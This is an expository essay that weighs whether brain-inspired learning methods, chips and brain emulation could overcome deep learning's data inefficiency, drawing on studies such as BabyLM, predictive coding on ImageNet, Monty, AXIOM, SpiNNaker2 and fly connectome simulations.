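Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work at Google DeepMind, thinks AI researchers have neglected the signals that networks learn from. In an essay for Asterisk, he divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but still use very simple training signals. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, while evolution may have given the brain many separate signals, which train different regions and switch on at different ages.

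Marblestone builds on a theory by Byrnes that divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly hardwired and sends the learning subsystem signals about what matters. The steering subsystem has its own simple senses, which can detect things like faces and sudden movement.

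The difficulty is that evolution could not specify in advance which concepts a person would learn. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone used a spider to explain the proposed solution. When something small and dark skitters towards a person, the steering subsystem triggers a flinch. Other circuits learn to predict the flinch a moment ahead from signals in the cortex. The cortex's concept of a spider is a useful predictor, so the word "spider" becomes enough to cause alarm. In the same way, a crude inborn reaction to faces or voices could become attached to learned concepts such as friendship and status, and push a child to learn from the right people.

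This would also explain how such a small genome can do so much. As Patel put it, a reward function can be one line of code, and a thousand such lines take up hardly any space.

Some biological evidence fits the theory. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Marblestone would expect specialised wiring to have evolved. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a song memorised from an older bird, and this corrective signal stops when the bird sings to a mate. Even a fruit fly has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different parts of its learning centre.

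These findings show that brains have many specialised signals, but not that the signals are why people learn quickly. An animal would need elaborate circuits for hunger, fear and mating anyway, and mice have plenty of them too. Marblestone calls his view a hunch and writes in Asterisk that testing the theory would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

If he is right, developers might be able to copy the ability very cheaply by adding the missing signals to networks they already have. But those networks would still be deep learning, so they would fail the first test for a new paradigm.

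### Active experience through several senses

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in. Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond* that a child has spent months lifting objects before learning the word "heavy", whereas a language model knows the word only from the words that appear around it in text. Babies first watch, then find out what their own movements do, and later test their ideas about cause and effect. A learner that can choose its next experiment should need fewer examples than one that can't choose its data. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* contrasts animals with typical neural networks, which it calls "disembodied passive consumers of data".

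In 2024, Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University trained a standard neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of six months and two years. The video covered about 1% of the child's waking life. The network learned to match video frames with the words the child was hearing at the time. Given a word such as "ball", it picked the correct picture out of four about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So a general-purpose network can learn some first nouns from very little data without any inborn knowledge of language. However, the test covered only 22 concepts, and the network benefited from the child's decisions about where to look.

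Interaction can also supply information that the data lacks. Deaf children in Nicaragua who had no shared language created one, with its own grammar, once schools brought them together. Byrnes uses this case to argue that people do much more than imitate. In reply, one of his readers cited a 2017 experiment by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, in which simulated agents with neural networks developed their own simple language because they had to cooperate. If interaction explains why people need so little data, deep learning can use it too.

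The senses are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because children who are blind from birth learn language and reason as well as anyone else. To the extent that active experience matters, the ability is harder to copy, because developers would need robots or good simulations, and a robot can't gather twenty years of experience in a week. The computation need not rise much, though, since the lifetime anchor already includes the brain's sensory processing.

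### How much of the gap deep learning has closed

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, asks researchers to train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. Since 2025 the rules have allowed up to ten passes through the text, but *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that they set no limit on computation. The best-known test, BLiMP, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing yields 50%.

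Bazin and colleagues reviewed the results up to 2026. The best model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million, while individual people score nearly 90%. The gap has almost closed on this measure, but it is much wider for the rarer constructions that linguists cite as evidence that grammar is inborn. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and even after training on 50 million words, models of this kind were hardly better than chance at forming questions. Training on speech addressed to children instead of Wikipedia made no consistent difference.

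The training signal did seem to matter. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Trained on 10 million words, it beat a GPT-2 model trained on 100 million words only to predict the next one. The two models differ in other ways, so the signal may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits Marblestone's suspicion that the cortex can predict any part of its input from any other part.

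Grammar is also the easiest part of what a child learns. In *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the best new model trained on 100 million words scored 78% on BLiMP, a grammar test, but 55% on a test of basic knowledge about the world, where guessing gives 50%. On a test of keeping track of objects as they are moved around in a text, it scored 22%, where guessing gives 20%.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tests how much more models can learn from a fixed amount of text, 200 million tokens, when computation is plentiful. With the usual settings, large models that reread the text too often began to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. The researchers prevented this with a penalty on large parameters, up to 30 times stronger than usual, and then averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that ordinary training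 would need 5.17 times as much text to match what this approach could achieve with unlimited computation. Starting from models that had already had general training, they got better results by training on 4 billion tokens of mathematics than the ordinary method did with 73 billion.

In March 2026, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* reported that a group of models with a combined 18 billion parameters learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from a billion.

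Deep learning has therefore narrowed the data gap by a factor of about five to ten. For GPT-3, the full gap was at least 100-fold and probably nearer 700-fold. It is far larger for the models of 2025 and 2026, though partly because they know more. The savings were found in small models, and Kim and colleagues could only extrapolate to larger ones. Even if a tenfold saving held for GPT-3, training it would still take about 70 lifetimes of text at the child's rate of listening.

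More computation alone will not close the rest of the gap. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens including repeats, according to *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026). The lifetime anchor of 10^24 FLOP is therefore enough to train a model with about 40 trillion parameters on one person's 320 million words, repeated ten times, which is about 90,000 parameters for each token of text. The largest single model that Kim and colleagues trained successfully had seven parameters per token, and their curve predicts that making it larger would soon bring almost no further improvement.

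## Assessing learning algorithms modelled on the brain

If extra computation will not close the data gap, a better learning algorithm might, and several groups are trying to model one on the brain. Most of them can cite a test in which their program matched or beat deep learning. The significance of such a result depends on which tasks the program can handle and how much data and computation it used, counting any knowledge built in by hand. It also depends on what the program was compared with, since researchers tend to tune their own method more carefully than the one they hope to beat.

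What matters most is whether a brain-inspired program keeps performing better as it grows. Deep learning also began with small demonstrations, such as the network that Yann LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. The same method kept improving for more than three decades as networks and datasets grew. A modest brain-inspired program could improve in a similar way, but its designers would have to show at least the early gains from making it larger.

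### Learning by local rules

Deep learning uses backpropagation to work out how to change each parameter. Backpropagation measures the error at the network's output and passes it backwards through every layer. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain does this, because a synapse probably has no access to an error that arose many cells away. A local learning rule changes each connection using only nearby signals. One of the best-developed local rules is predictive coding, in which each layer predicts the activity of the next and each connection changes to reduce the error in its own prediction.

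A tiny network shows the difference. It has one input unit, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1. The first connection multiplies it by 1 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so the output is 2. The correct answer is 3.

Backpropagation starts from the output, which is 1 too low. Strengthening the second connection by a small amount raises the output by that amount, because the hidden unit's value is 1. Strengthening the first by the same amount raises the output twice as much, because the second connection doubles whatever reaches it. Backpropagation therefore changes the first connection twice as much as the second, which requires carrying the output error back through the second connection.

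In predictive coding, the programmer holds the output at the correct answer, 3, and lets the hidden unit's value, h, move. The first connection predicts that h will be 1, and the second predicts that the output will be 2h. The hidden unit settles where the sum of the squared prediction errors is smallest:

(h − 1)² + (3 − 2h)²

This happens at h = 1.4, which leaves an error of 0.4 at the hidden unit and 0.2 at the output. Each connection changes in proportion to its input times the error in its prediction. That gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for the first connection and 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28 for the second. Both changes go in the right direction and the first is again larger, although each unit has responded only to its neighbours.

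The proportions still differ from those of backpropagation. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, nearly removed the difference by nudging the output slightly towards the answer instead of holding it there. The errors that result are tiny, so the program divides them by the strength of the nudge. For the network above, the three methods give these changes:

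| Method | First connection | Second connection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Predictive coding, output held at 3 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| Predictive coding, output nudged with strength 0.01 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 1.96 |

The absolute sizes of the changes matter little, because the programmer multiplies them all by a chosen learning rate. As the nudge shrinks towards zero, the changes approach those of gradient descent. Kerjan and colleagues got their best results by nudging the output once towards the answer and once away from it, and taking the difference, which cancels most of the remaining inaccuracy.

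With this method they trained a ten-layer predictive coding network on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network's five best guesses missed the correct category 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. Earlier predictive coding networks had got no further than Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of the dataset. The nudge mattered more on harder tasks. Holding the output near the answer worked about as well as the nudge on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures, but much worse on a shrunken version of ImageNet.

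This is a real advance, but it brings predictive coding only to roughly the level deep learning had reached in 2013. The winning entries in the annual ImageNet contest had error rates of about 15% in 2012 and 7% in 2014.

Depth has been the main obstacle, because the error signal weakens as it spreads from layer to layer until it is too small for the computer to represent. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results comparable to backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in networks of more than seven layers. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) rescaled the signals to train networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and items of clothing. Nobody has yet shown a local rule of this kind matching backpropagation on a large language model. The doctoral thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural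 Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes very deep networks and ImageNet as the main challenge, and language models trained on trillions of tokens as a much harder one.

These researchers measure success by how closely a local rule reproduces backpropagation. Even a perfect copy would need just as many examples as backpropagation, so it would not give a program the human ability to learn from little data. On ordinary chips it would also need more computation, because the network has to settle into a new state for each example before any connection changes. Physical devices that settle by themselves might do this step with very little energy, which is the main practical attraction of the approach. Kerjan and colleagues are unsure whether their own version could run efficiently on such hardware.

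A predictive coding network trained in this way also fails the first test for a new paradigm, because it is a many-layered network that approximates gradient descent. If anything, the ImageNet result supports Millidge's side of the argument about the cortex, since it shows that cells with only local information could learn much as deep networks do. Zador and colleagues call predictive coding influential but note that the direct evidence for it in the brain is still contested.

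### Many small models that vote

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot handheld computer before turning to neuroscience, has a theory that departs further from deep learning. The cortex consists of many similar columns, each receiving input from a small patch of the skin, the retina or another sense organ. Hawkins proposes that every column learns complete models of objects. On the usual view, a column detects one feature and passes it up a hierarchy, and only the top represents a whole object. Hawkins calls his theory the Thousand Brains theory because thousands of columns may each have their own model of the same coffee cup.

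A column's model depends on a reference frame, a set of coordinates attached to the object. The column stores each feature it senses along with the feature's location on the object, so it represents a cup as a curved surface with a rim above it and a handle to one side. Because the coordinates are attached to the cup, the model still applies when the cup moves or turns.

Hawkins and his colleagues are building this theory into a program called Monty, named after Vernon Mountcastle, the neuroscientist who proposed that the whole cortex uses one basic procedure. *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation* (2026), which proposes an addition to Monty, describes how the program works. Each artificial column, called a learning module, receives input from one sensor patch and keeps a list of hypotheses about which object it is touching or seeing, with a running score of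 the evidence for each. As the sensor moves, hypotheses that predicted the new sensation gain evidence and the others lose it. If the evidence for the best hypothesis stops growing, the module tries new hypotheses for a few steps.

The modules also vote by sending each other their hypotheses and the evidence for them. Two sensors on one cup should be at different places, such as the rim and the handle, so a module first adjusts each vote it receives for the distance between its sensor and the sender's. It then raises the score of any of its own hypotheses that agree with the vote. Modules that could each have mistaken the cup for a bowl can therefore identify it together, and Monty recognises objects in fewer steps when it has more modules.

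In *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), Monty learned to recognise 77 household objects and their orientations in a simulator. It stores new information only at the current location in the current reference frame, so it can learn objects one after another, whereas a deep network trained by gradient descent tends to lose some of what it learned earlier. Monty also compared well with deep learning in the amount of computation it needed to recognise an object, especially when it could choose where to move its sensor.

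Of the systems in this section, Monty has perhaps the best claim to use a different principle of learning. It stores what it senses directly, without gradient descent. But recognising 77 objects is a very small task. Monty's designers also help it a great deal by building in the assumption that the world contains objects in three-dimensional space and by supplying the position and movement of its sensors. A fair comparison with an image network has to count that help, as well as the millions of photographs the network may have been trained on before the household objects.

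The larger difficulty is that the experiments show more modules recognising the same kinds of object faster, but don't test a wider range of abilities. Hawkins thinks that people also store abstract ideas, such as democracy or a mathematical proof, in reference frames, and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) says the same learning modules should work at any level of abstraction. It also describes Monty as a simple, first-generation implementation. Until a later version learns something without a physical shape, there is little reason to believe that the approach extends from recognising objects such as cups to doing science.

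### Learning games from a few minutes of play

*AXIOM* (2025) describes a program from the company VERSES that learns simple video games very quickly, again without gradient descent. The program is based on active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain. An active-inference program builds a model of its surroundings and tracks how uncertain each part of the model is. It chooses actions both for the reward they should bring and for the uncertainty they should remove.

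For each frame of a game, AXIOM does the following:

1. It groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, a colour and a size. If none of its existing objects explains some of the pixels, it adds another.
2. It assigns every object a type based on colour and shape, so anything it learns about one red ball applies to all of them.
3. It matches each object's movement to a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding or bouncing. Each motion is a linear rule that multiplies the object's current state by one set of numbers and adds another. When no rule fits, it adds a new one.
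4. It predicts which motion each object will follow next, and whether the player will score, from the object's type, the nearest other object and the player's action.

To choose a move, AXIOM runs this model forwards for various possible actions and compares the expected reward and information. It also periodically merges parts of the model that do the same job. For example, if a ball has bounced off a wall in several places, one general rule can replace several specific ones.

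VERSES compared AXIOM with DreamerV3, a deep learning system that also builds a model of its environment and practises inside it. Each program had 10,000 steps of play in Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games. That is about 17 minutes at ten steps a second. AXIOM did better overall, with scores up to 60% higher according to VERSES.

The AXIOM paper introduces its own games, designed to show how quickly a program learns. Everything on the screen is a single-coloured shape that moves smoothly and occasionally bumps into something. The games deliberately leave out the complicated pictures, complicated physics and long-delayed rewards that make standard tests hard, because the paper argues that these hide the speed of learning. AXIOM already contains the assumption that the world consists of blobs that move in simple ways and interact when they are close, whereas DreamerV3 has to discover this during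 its 17 minutes.

One of the ablations, experiments that alter or remove part of a system, shows that such knowledge is a very good substitute for experience when a program has so little time to learn. AXIOM normally learns how close two objects have to be before they affect each other. When the researchers supplied that distance themselves, the program scored higher on most of the games, but they had to choose a suitable value for each game.

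The limit of 10,000 steps also favours a program that starts with the right assumptions, because the test ends after a few minutes and a slower but more flexible learner may overtake that program later. DreamerV3 is more flexible. It has learned, without human examples, to collect diamonds in Minecraft, a three-dimensional game in which this requires a long series of preparatory steps. The AXIOM paper acknowledges that AXIOM has not been tried on complicated control tasks of this kind. Its result is good evidence that a program with suitable assumptions can learn from little data without gradient descent, but weak evidence that anyone knows which assumptions would suit the whole world.

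### What became of Vicarious

A similar result caused some excitement in 2017, long enough ago to see what followed. Dileep George, who had worked with Hawkins on an earlier theory of the cortex, co-founded the company Vicarious to build AI on principles from neuroscience. In the journal *Science*, he and his colleagues described a program that read CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to tell people from machines.

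The program, called a recursive cortical network, treated the outline of a letter separately from its surface, as the visual cortex seems to do, so it recognised an A whether the letter was solid, hollow or patterned. Connections between neighbouring pieces of an outline let the letter bend without breaking apart. To read a word, the program searched for the arrangement of letters that best explained the picture, allowing for overlap between letters.

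It needed only a few clean examples of each character, and it solved 66.6% of puzzles from reCAPTCHA, Google's widely used system. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles. A deep network that George and colleagues trained for comparison needed about 50,000 times as much training data. The deep network's accuracy also fell from about 90% to 38% when they increased the space between letters by 15%, a change too small for most people to notice.

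In sample efficiency, this result was more impressive than AXIOM's, because other people had designed the task to defeat machines. But the advantage came from assumptions that suit letters, which have clear outlines, number only a few dozen, and have surfaces that don't help identify them. Photographs of animals and streets differ in all these respects, and language has no outlines. The method never became competitive with deep learning on these more general tasks, while deep networks became less fragile as developers trained them on more varied data. General-purpose models now read distorted text without being designed to.

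Vicarious turned to industrial robots that pick and pack goods. Alphabet, Google's parent company, bought it in 2022, reportedly for about $100 million, less than investors had put in. The robotics business joined Alphabet's subsidiary Intrinsic, and George and some of the researchers went to DeepMind.

Vicarious is only one company, and it may have needed more time or money, so other brain-inspired methods may not end this way. But its history does show that beating deep learning by a factor of thousands on one task reveals little about performance on the next. A more informative test would be to give a program a problem its designers did not have in mind when they chose its assumptions.

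### The largest new investment

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, invested in Vicarious and in 2026 backed a much larger attempt, Flourish. Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who earlier led the creation of Microsoft's Internet Explorer, founded the company in 2025 with Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Deutscher (2026), in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, relays a Wired report that Flourish raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, with about a fifth of the money coming from Bezos.

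Flourish wants to find what its founders call the brain's core algorithm. It is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes, which can show individual synapses, and the cortical column will be one of its main subjects. The Next Web's *The man who built Internet Explorer wants to teach AI to think* reports that the company intends to turn its findings into new software rather than new chips. If it succeeded, it could therefore use existing hardware.

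Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years, by 2031. InternetUA's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same Wired report, gives a timeline of seven to ten years (2033 to 2036) for a full analogue of the human brain. Both dates fall before 2041. In the meantime, the company plans to release a model for consumer devices that keeps learning while people use it, with a memory based on the hippocampus, the part of the brain that stores new experiences.

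Most of Flourish's public claims are about electricity. The company calculates that a data-centre graphics card uses about 30 times as much power as the brain's 20 watts, and hopes to cut that more than tenfold. *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish, A $500 Million Startup* (Tech Times, 2026) puts the target at 20 to 50 watts. But a program that runs on 20 watts may still need an enormous training run, so meeting the target would not by itself overturn a compute-anchored forecast. A modern card already performs roughly the 10^15 operations a second that Carlsmith thought would probably match a brain. If he was right, finding the right program to run on the card matters much more than cutting its power use thirtyfold.

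Flourish also says that the wiring of the fruit fly's nervous system has proved ten times as efficient as a transformer, according to InternetUA. That would be interesting if it held for a useful task at a useful size, but the company has not published a model or benchmark that would let anyone check. Flourish had no commercial product when it was raising the money, according to The Next Web.

The investment shows that some wealthy investors think a brain-inspired breakthrough is possible, but not that they think it likely. A company that found the algorithm behind human intelligence would be worth trillions of dollars, so a 1% chance of success could justify a valuation of $2.5 billion. Flourish has also raised little by the industry's standards. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend more than $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, 1,300 times as much as Flourish has raised.

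### How close neuroscience is to a usable theory

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation held a workshop where about seventy researchers and programme managers discussed what AI research could still learn from the brain. Zador and colleagues make the most organised case for optimism in a paper that grew out of the workshop. They argue that scaling alone probably won't enable AI to handle the physical world, keep learning after training, or use data and energy as sparingly as animals do.

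Zador and colleagues recommend copying the brain's division of labour for continual learning. The hippocampus can store an event after a single exposure, while the cortex changes slowly and learns what many events have in common. During sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events, which gradually transfers them to the cortex without erasing older knowledge. Chemicals such as dopamine and acetylcholine control which regions learn and how much. A deployed language model usually has nothing equivalent. It can look up a document or keep a long conversation in its context, but its parameters stay the same.

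Zador and colleagues argue from history that neuroscience has supplied many of AI's best ideas, and they conclude that the next important ones will most likely come from neuroscience too. For example, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered how the visual cortex builds up an image in stages, Kunihiko Fukushima turned their discovery into a network design, and LeCun developed that design into the convolutional networks that made image recognition work.

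This may well be true, but it doesn't make a new paradigm likely. Convolutional networks were a new design within deep learning, and LeCun trained them by backpropagation. On that precedent, a discovery about the hippocampus would probably become another component of a large neural network. Several of the workshop's five-year goals are for components of this kind, including memory systems that researchers can test as modules within existing AI frameworks. Such a component might speed up progress a great deal, but it would count as an algorithmic improvement to deep learning.

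The goal closest to a brain-like learner is a system that organises itself from a compact set of rules, as a brain grows from a genome, and has useful knowledge before its training begins. The paper places this ten to twenty years away, between about 2036 and 2046. It adds that in fast-moving fields, five-year predictions tend to be too optimistic and ten- to twenty-year predictions too cautious, citing the Human Genome Project, which finished early. Even so, the midpoint of that range is 2041, and a research system that met the goal would still have to improve enough to transform the economy.

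Byrnes is just as convinced that the brain contains something AI researchers have missed, but he thinks much less of what neuroscientists have found so far. The dozens of theories about what each layer of the cortex does contradict one another and have produced only toy models.

The systems described here mostly support his view. Predictive coding, the Thousand Brains theory and active inference give different accounts of what the brain does, and no experiment has settled which is right. The programs based on them recognise photographs, handle cups and play simple games.

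Byrnes does not think this means success is far off. Neuroscientists have published perhaps 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he expects researchers to be able to use those details quickly once somebody has the right outline. Progress could therefore look negligible for years and then become very fast. But we cannot infer from this when somebody will find that outline. Predictive coding has moved to harder tasks over time, though mainly by becoming more like backpropagation. Monty and AXIOM have no such record yet, so forecasters have no trend in their results to extend to 2041.

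## Assessing brain-like chips and brain emulation

Researchers can copy other features of the brain without knowing how it learns. Engineers build chips that communicate in short pulses, as nerve cells do, and a few companies compute with living neurons. Some neuroscientists hope to scan an entire brain and run the copy on a computer. Enthusiasts often point out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but a system that matched that figure might still need a giant training run.

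### Why saving energy does not save training

Reducing the electricity a chip uses per operation doesn't necessarily reduce the number of examples or operations a learner needs in training to reach the same ability, or vice versa.

Suppose engineers built a chip as energy-efficient as the brain. *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) estimates that the brain performs about 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule. If one synaptic operation counts as one FLOP, repeating Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on this chip would take about 7 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in its first 32 years, about 1/1,250 as much. Because the chip and the brain use the same energy per operation, the whole difference comes from the number of operations. The training run would also need as much data as it did on existing chips.

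Language models have closed much of the energy gap with the brain, but the data gap remains. The brain runs on 20 watts, so a person talking at 100 to 300 words a minute uses roughly two to six joules per token. Olin-Ammentorp found that language models on an older Nvidia card use about the same or less. This comparison favours the language models, because it includes some hardly better than GPT-2. But people can change their behaviour after one experience, using almost no energy, whereas adapting a large model typically takes 0.1% to 1% of the computation used to train it.

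In a compute-anchored forecast, a more energy-efficient chip can lower the price of computation but not the amount needed. It doesn't lower the price much either, because the chips cost much more than the electricity. A data-centre card performs roughly 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule in practice, so a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 700,000 kilowatt-hours. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $56,000. Such a run cost $670,000 in total in mid-2025, so free electricity would have reduced the cost by about 8%.

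### Chips that work in spikes

In an ordinary neural network, every unit calculates a number for every input. A unit in a spiking network adds up the pulses, or spikes, that reach it and sends out its own spike only when the total reaches a threshold. The total shrinks over time. Suppose it halves every millisecond, the threshold is 1, and a spike worth 0.6 arrives each millisecond. The total rises from 0.6 to 0.9 to 1.05, so the unit fires on the third spike and resets to zero. If the spikes came three milliseconds apart, the total would never reach 1 and the unit would never fire.

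Graphics cards gain little from having most neurons inactive at any given time. They are built for large, regular calculations and spend much of their energy moving parameters from separate memory. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the layout of nervous tissue, put a small memory beside each of many small processors and do most of their work only when a signal arrives.

Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues (2026), in *The SpiNNaker2 chip*, describe one such chip from Dresden and Manchester. It has 152 processors and can simulate about 150,000 spiking neurons on roughly two watts. Each processor wakes every millisecond, looks up which of its neurons the latest spikes affect, updates their totals and sends out any new spikes. The team measured its energy use and speed against Nvidia graphics cards:

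| Task | Nvidia card | Energy used by SpiNNaker2 | Speed of SpiNNaker2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a language model whose units are mostly silent, one query at a time | A100 | 18 times less | 8 times slower |
| One training step of a spiking network | RTX 4070 | 3 times less | – |
| A large matrix multiplication from a transformer | A100 | 4 times more | 700 times slower |

The chip saves energy when most of its units are idle, but it does badly at the large multiplications that take up most of a transformer's training. It also leaves the learning method unchanged. The spiking network in the second row learns by a version of backpropagation. Researchers trained another, which recognises hand gestures with 92% accuracy, on conventional hardware and then moved it to the chip.

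Intel's Loihi 2 chip has circuits designed specifically for spiking neurons. According to Scholze and colleagues, it fits about a million neurons and draws 1.5 to 2.5 watts, but supports fewer kinds of algorithm. Intel combined 1,152 of these chips in Hala Point. *Mainstream AI workloads too resource-hungry?* (Pereira 2024) calls it Intel's largest neuromorphic computer. Intel reported that Hala Point performs more than 15 trillion simple operations per joule on conventional neural networks, close to the estimate for the brain. Those networks still needed as much training data as they would on other machines.

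The largest spiking language models relied on conventional training too. *SpikingBrain explained* (Popular AI, 2026) describes two from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The researchers converted an existing transformer, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and continued training it on about 150 billion tokens, using Chinese graphics cards. Most of SpikingBrain's knowledge therefore came from a large deep learning run. The project became known for a claimed 100-fold speedup, which referred to how soon a model starts answering a very long prompt.

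A neuromorphic chip could meet the four tests only if it ran a new learning method, so finding that method is the limiting step. The chip might make the method cheaper to use, but nobody would have to wait for the chip if existing hardware were already powerful enough to run the method (a "hardware overhang").

### Computing with living neurons

Living neurons already have the brain's learning rule, so computing with them doesn't require discovering it. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains how these systems work. Researchers grow neurons on a grid of electrodes. A computer stimulates the neurons with information about a task, interprets their activity as an action, and stimulates them again according to the result. Pumps supply nutrients and remove waste.

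The best-known controlled test of living neurons is DishBrain, which Cortical Labs, an Australian company, and its academic partners published in 2022. About 800,000 human or mouse neurons moved the paddle in the video game Pong. They received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Rallies grew longer within five minutes, though the neurons remained poor players. Cultures that received no such feedback did not improve in the same way. Cortical Labs researchers later reported that their cultures improved faster than standard deep learning programs given the same few minutes of play. As with AXIOM, such a short test is a weak guide to what either system could eventually learn.

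Companies' claims about energy go much further. FinalSpark, which rents out access to living neurons over the internet, has advertised that they use a million times less power than digital chips. Such claims usually rely on what a whole brain can do. Schottlender and colleagues, for example, contrast the brain's 20 watts with the 29.6 megawatts of the supercomputer El Capitan. A DishBrain culture has about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a brain and little of its organisation, and it depends on a computer and life-support equipment. The field also lacks agreed benchmarks, so researchers can't easily compare systems.

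Lab-grown neural tissue falls outside deep learning, since the neurons don't learn by gradient descent, but nothing so far suggests that it could produce transformative AI. The main obstacle is growing tissue with enough structure to learn something complicated. A cortex gets its structure from years of development inside a body, and nobody has reproduced that in a dish.

### Replacing training with a scan

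A brain emulation is a computer model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, contrast it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that is not in the diary, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation could draw on the memory itself. Making one involves five steps:

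1. **Record the living brain.** Researchers measure when neurons fire, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a cell is active.
2. **Preserve and image it.** After death, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. A newer method swells the tissue in a gel until a light microscope can show the synapses.
3. **Trace the wiring.** Software follows each neuron through the images and finds its synapses, and people correct the mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, or connectome.
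4. **Infer how each cell behaves.** The recordings and chemical labels help researchers estimate how easily a neuron fires, how strong its synapses are and how these change with experience.
5. **Run the model.** A computer calculates the activity of all the cells and connects them to a simulated or robotic body.

Scanning a brain would replace training because it would copy what the brain has already learned, which is stored largely in its connections. An accurate emulation of a chemist would know chemistry without having to learn it in simulation.

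This advantage depends on copying one particular person. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains and have nobody's memories. Such an emulation might still have to learn chemistry, which would require some training and an accurate account of how synapses change.

### How much researchers have mapped

Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed progress on five species. Their figures show that mapping has advanced much further in small animals than in mammals:

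| Species | Neurons | Wiring diagram | Best recording of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete since 1986 | About half of all neurons |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons |
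| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, less than 0.0001% of the brain | Very small areas |

The cubic millimetre of mouse brain comes from the visual cortex and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have corrected the tracing of only a small fraction of those neurons. In the human sample, they fully corrected the tracing of 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete map so far, covering the brain and central nervous system of a male fruit fly. The map contains more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. It includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and body and was missing from some earlier maps.

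### What happened when people ran a fly

The fly brain is the best test so far of how much a wiring diagram can do by itself. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes the simplest attempt, which Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. They gave every neuron in the model identical properties and set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses times a single constant, positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make a fly feed. The wiring alone was enough to reproduce a simple reflex. However, most of the model brain stayed inactive, and the model could not learn.

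In March 2026, the company Eon Systems attracted wide attention by connecting this model to a simulated body. The virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how much of this behaviour comes from outside the brain model. The company picked a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and set by hand how strongly each affected speed or turning. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, then moved the legs. Signals from the eyes entered the brain model but had little effect on behaviour.

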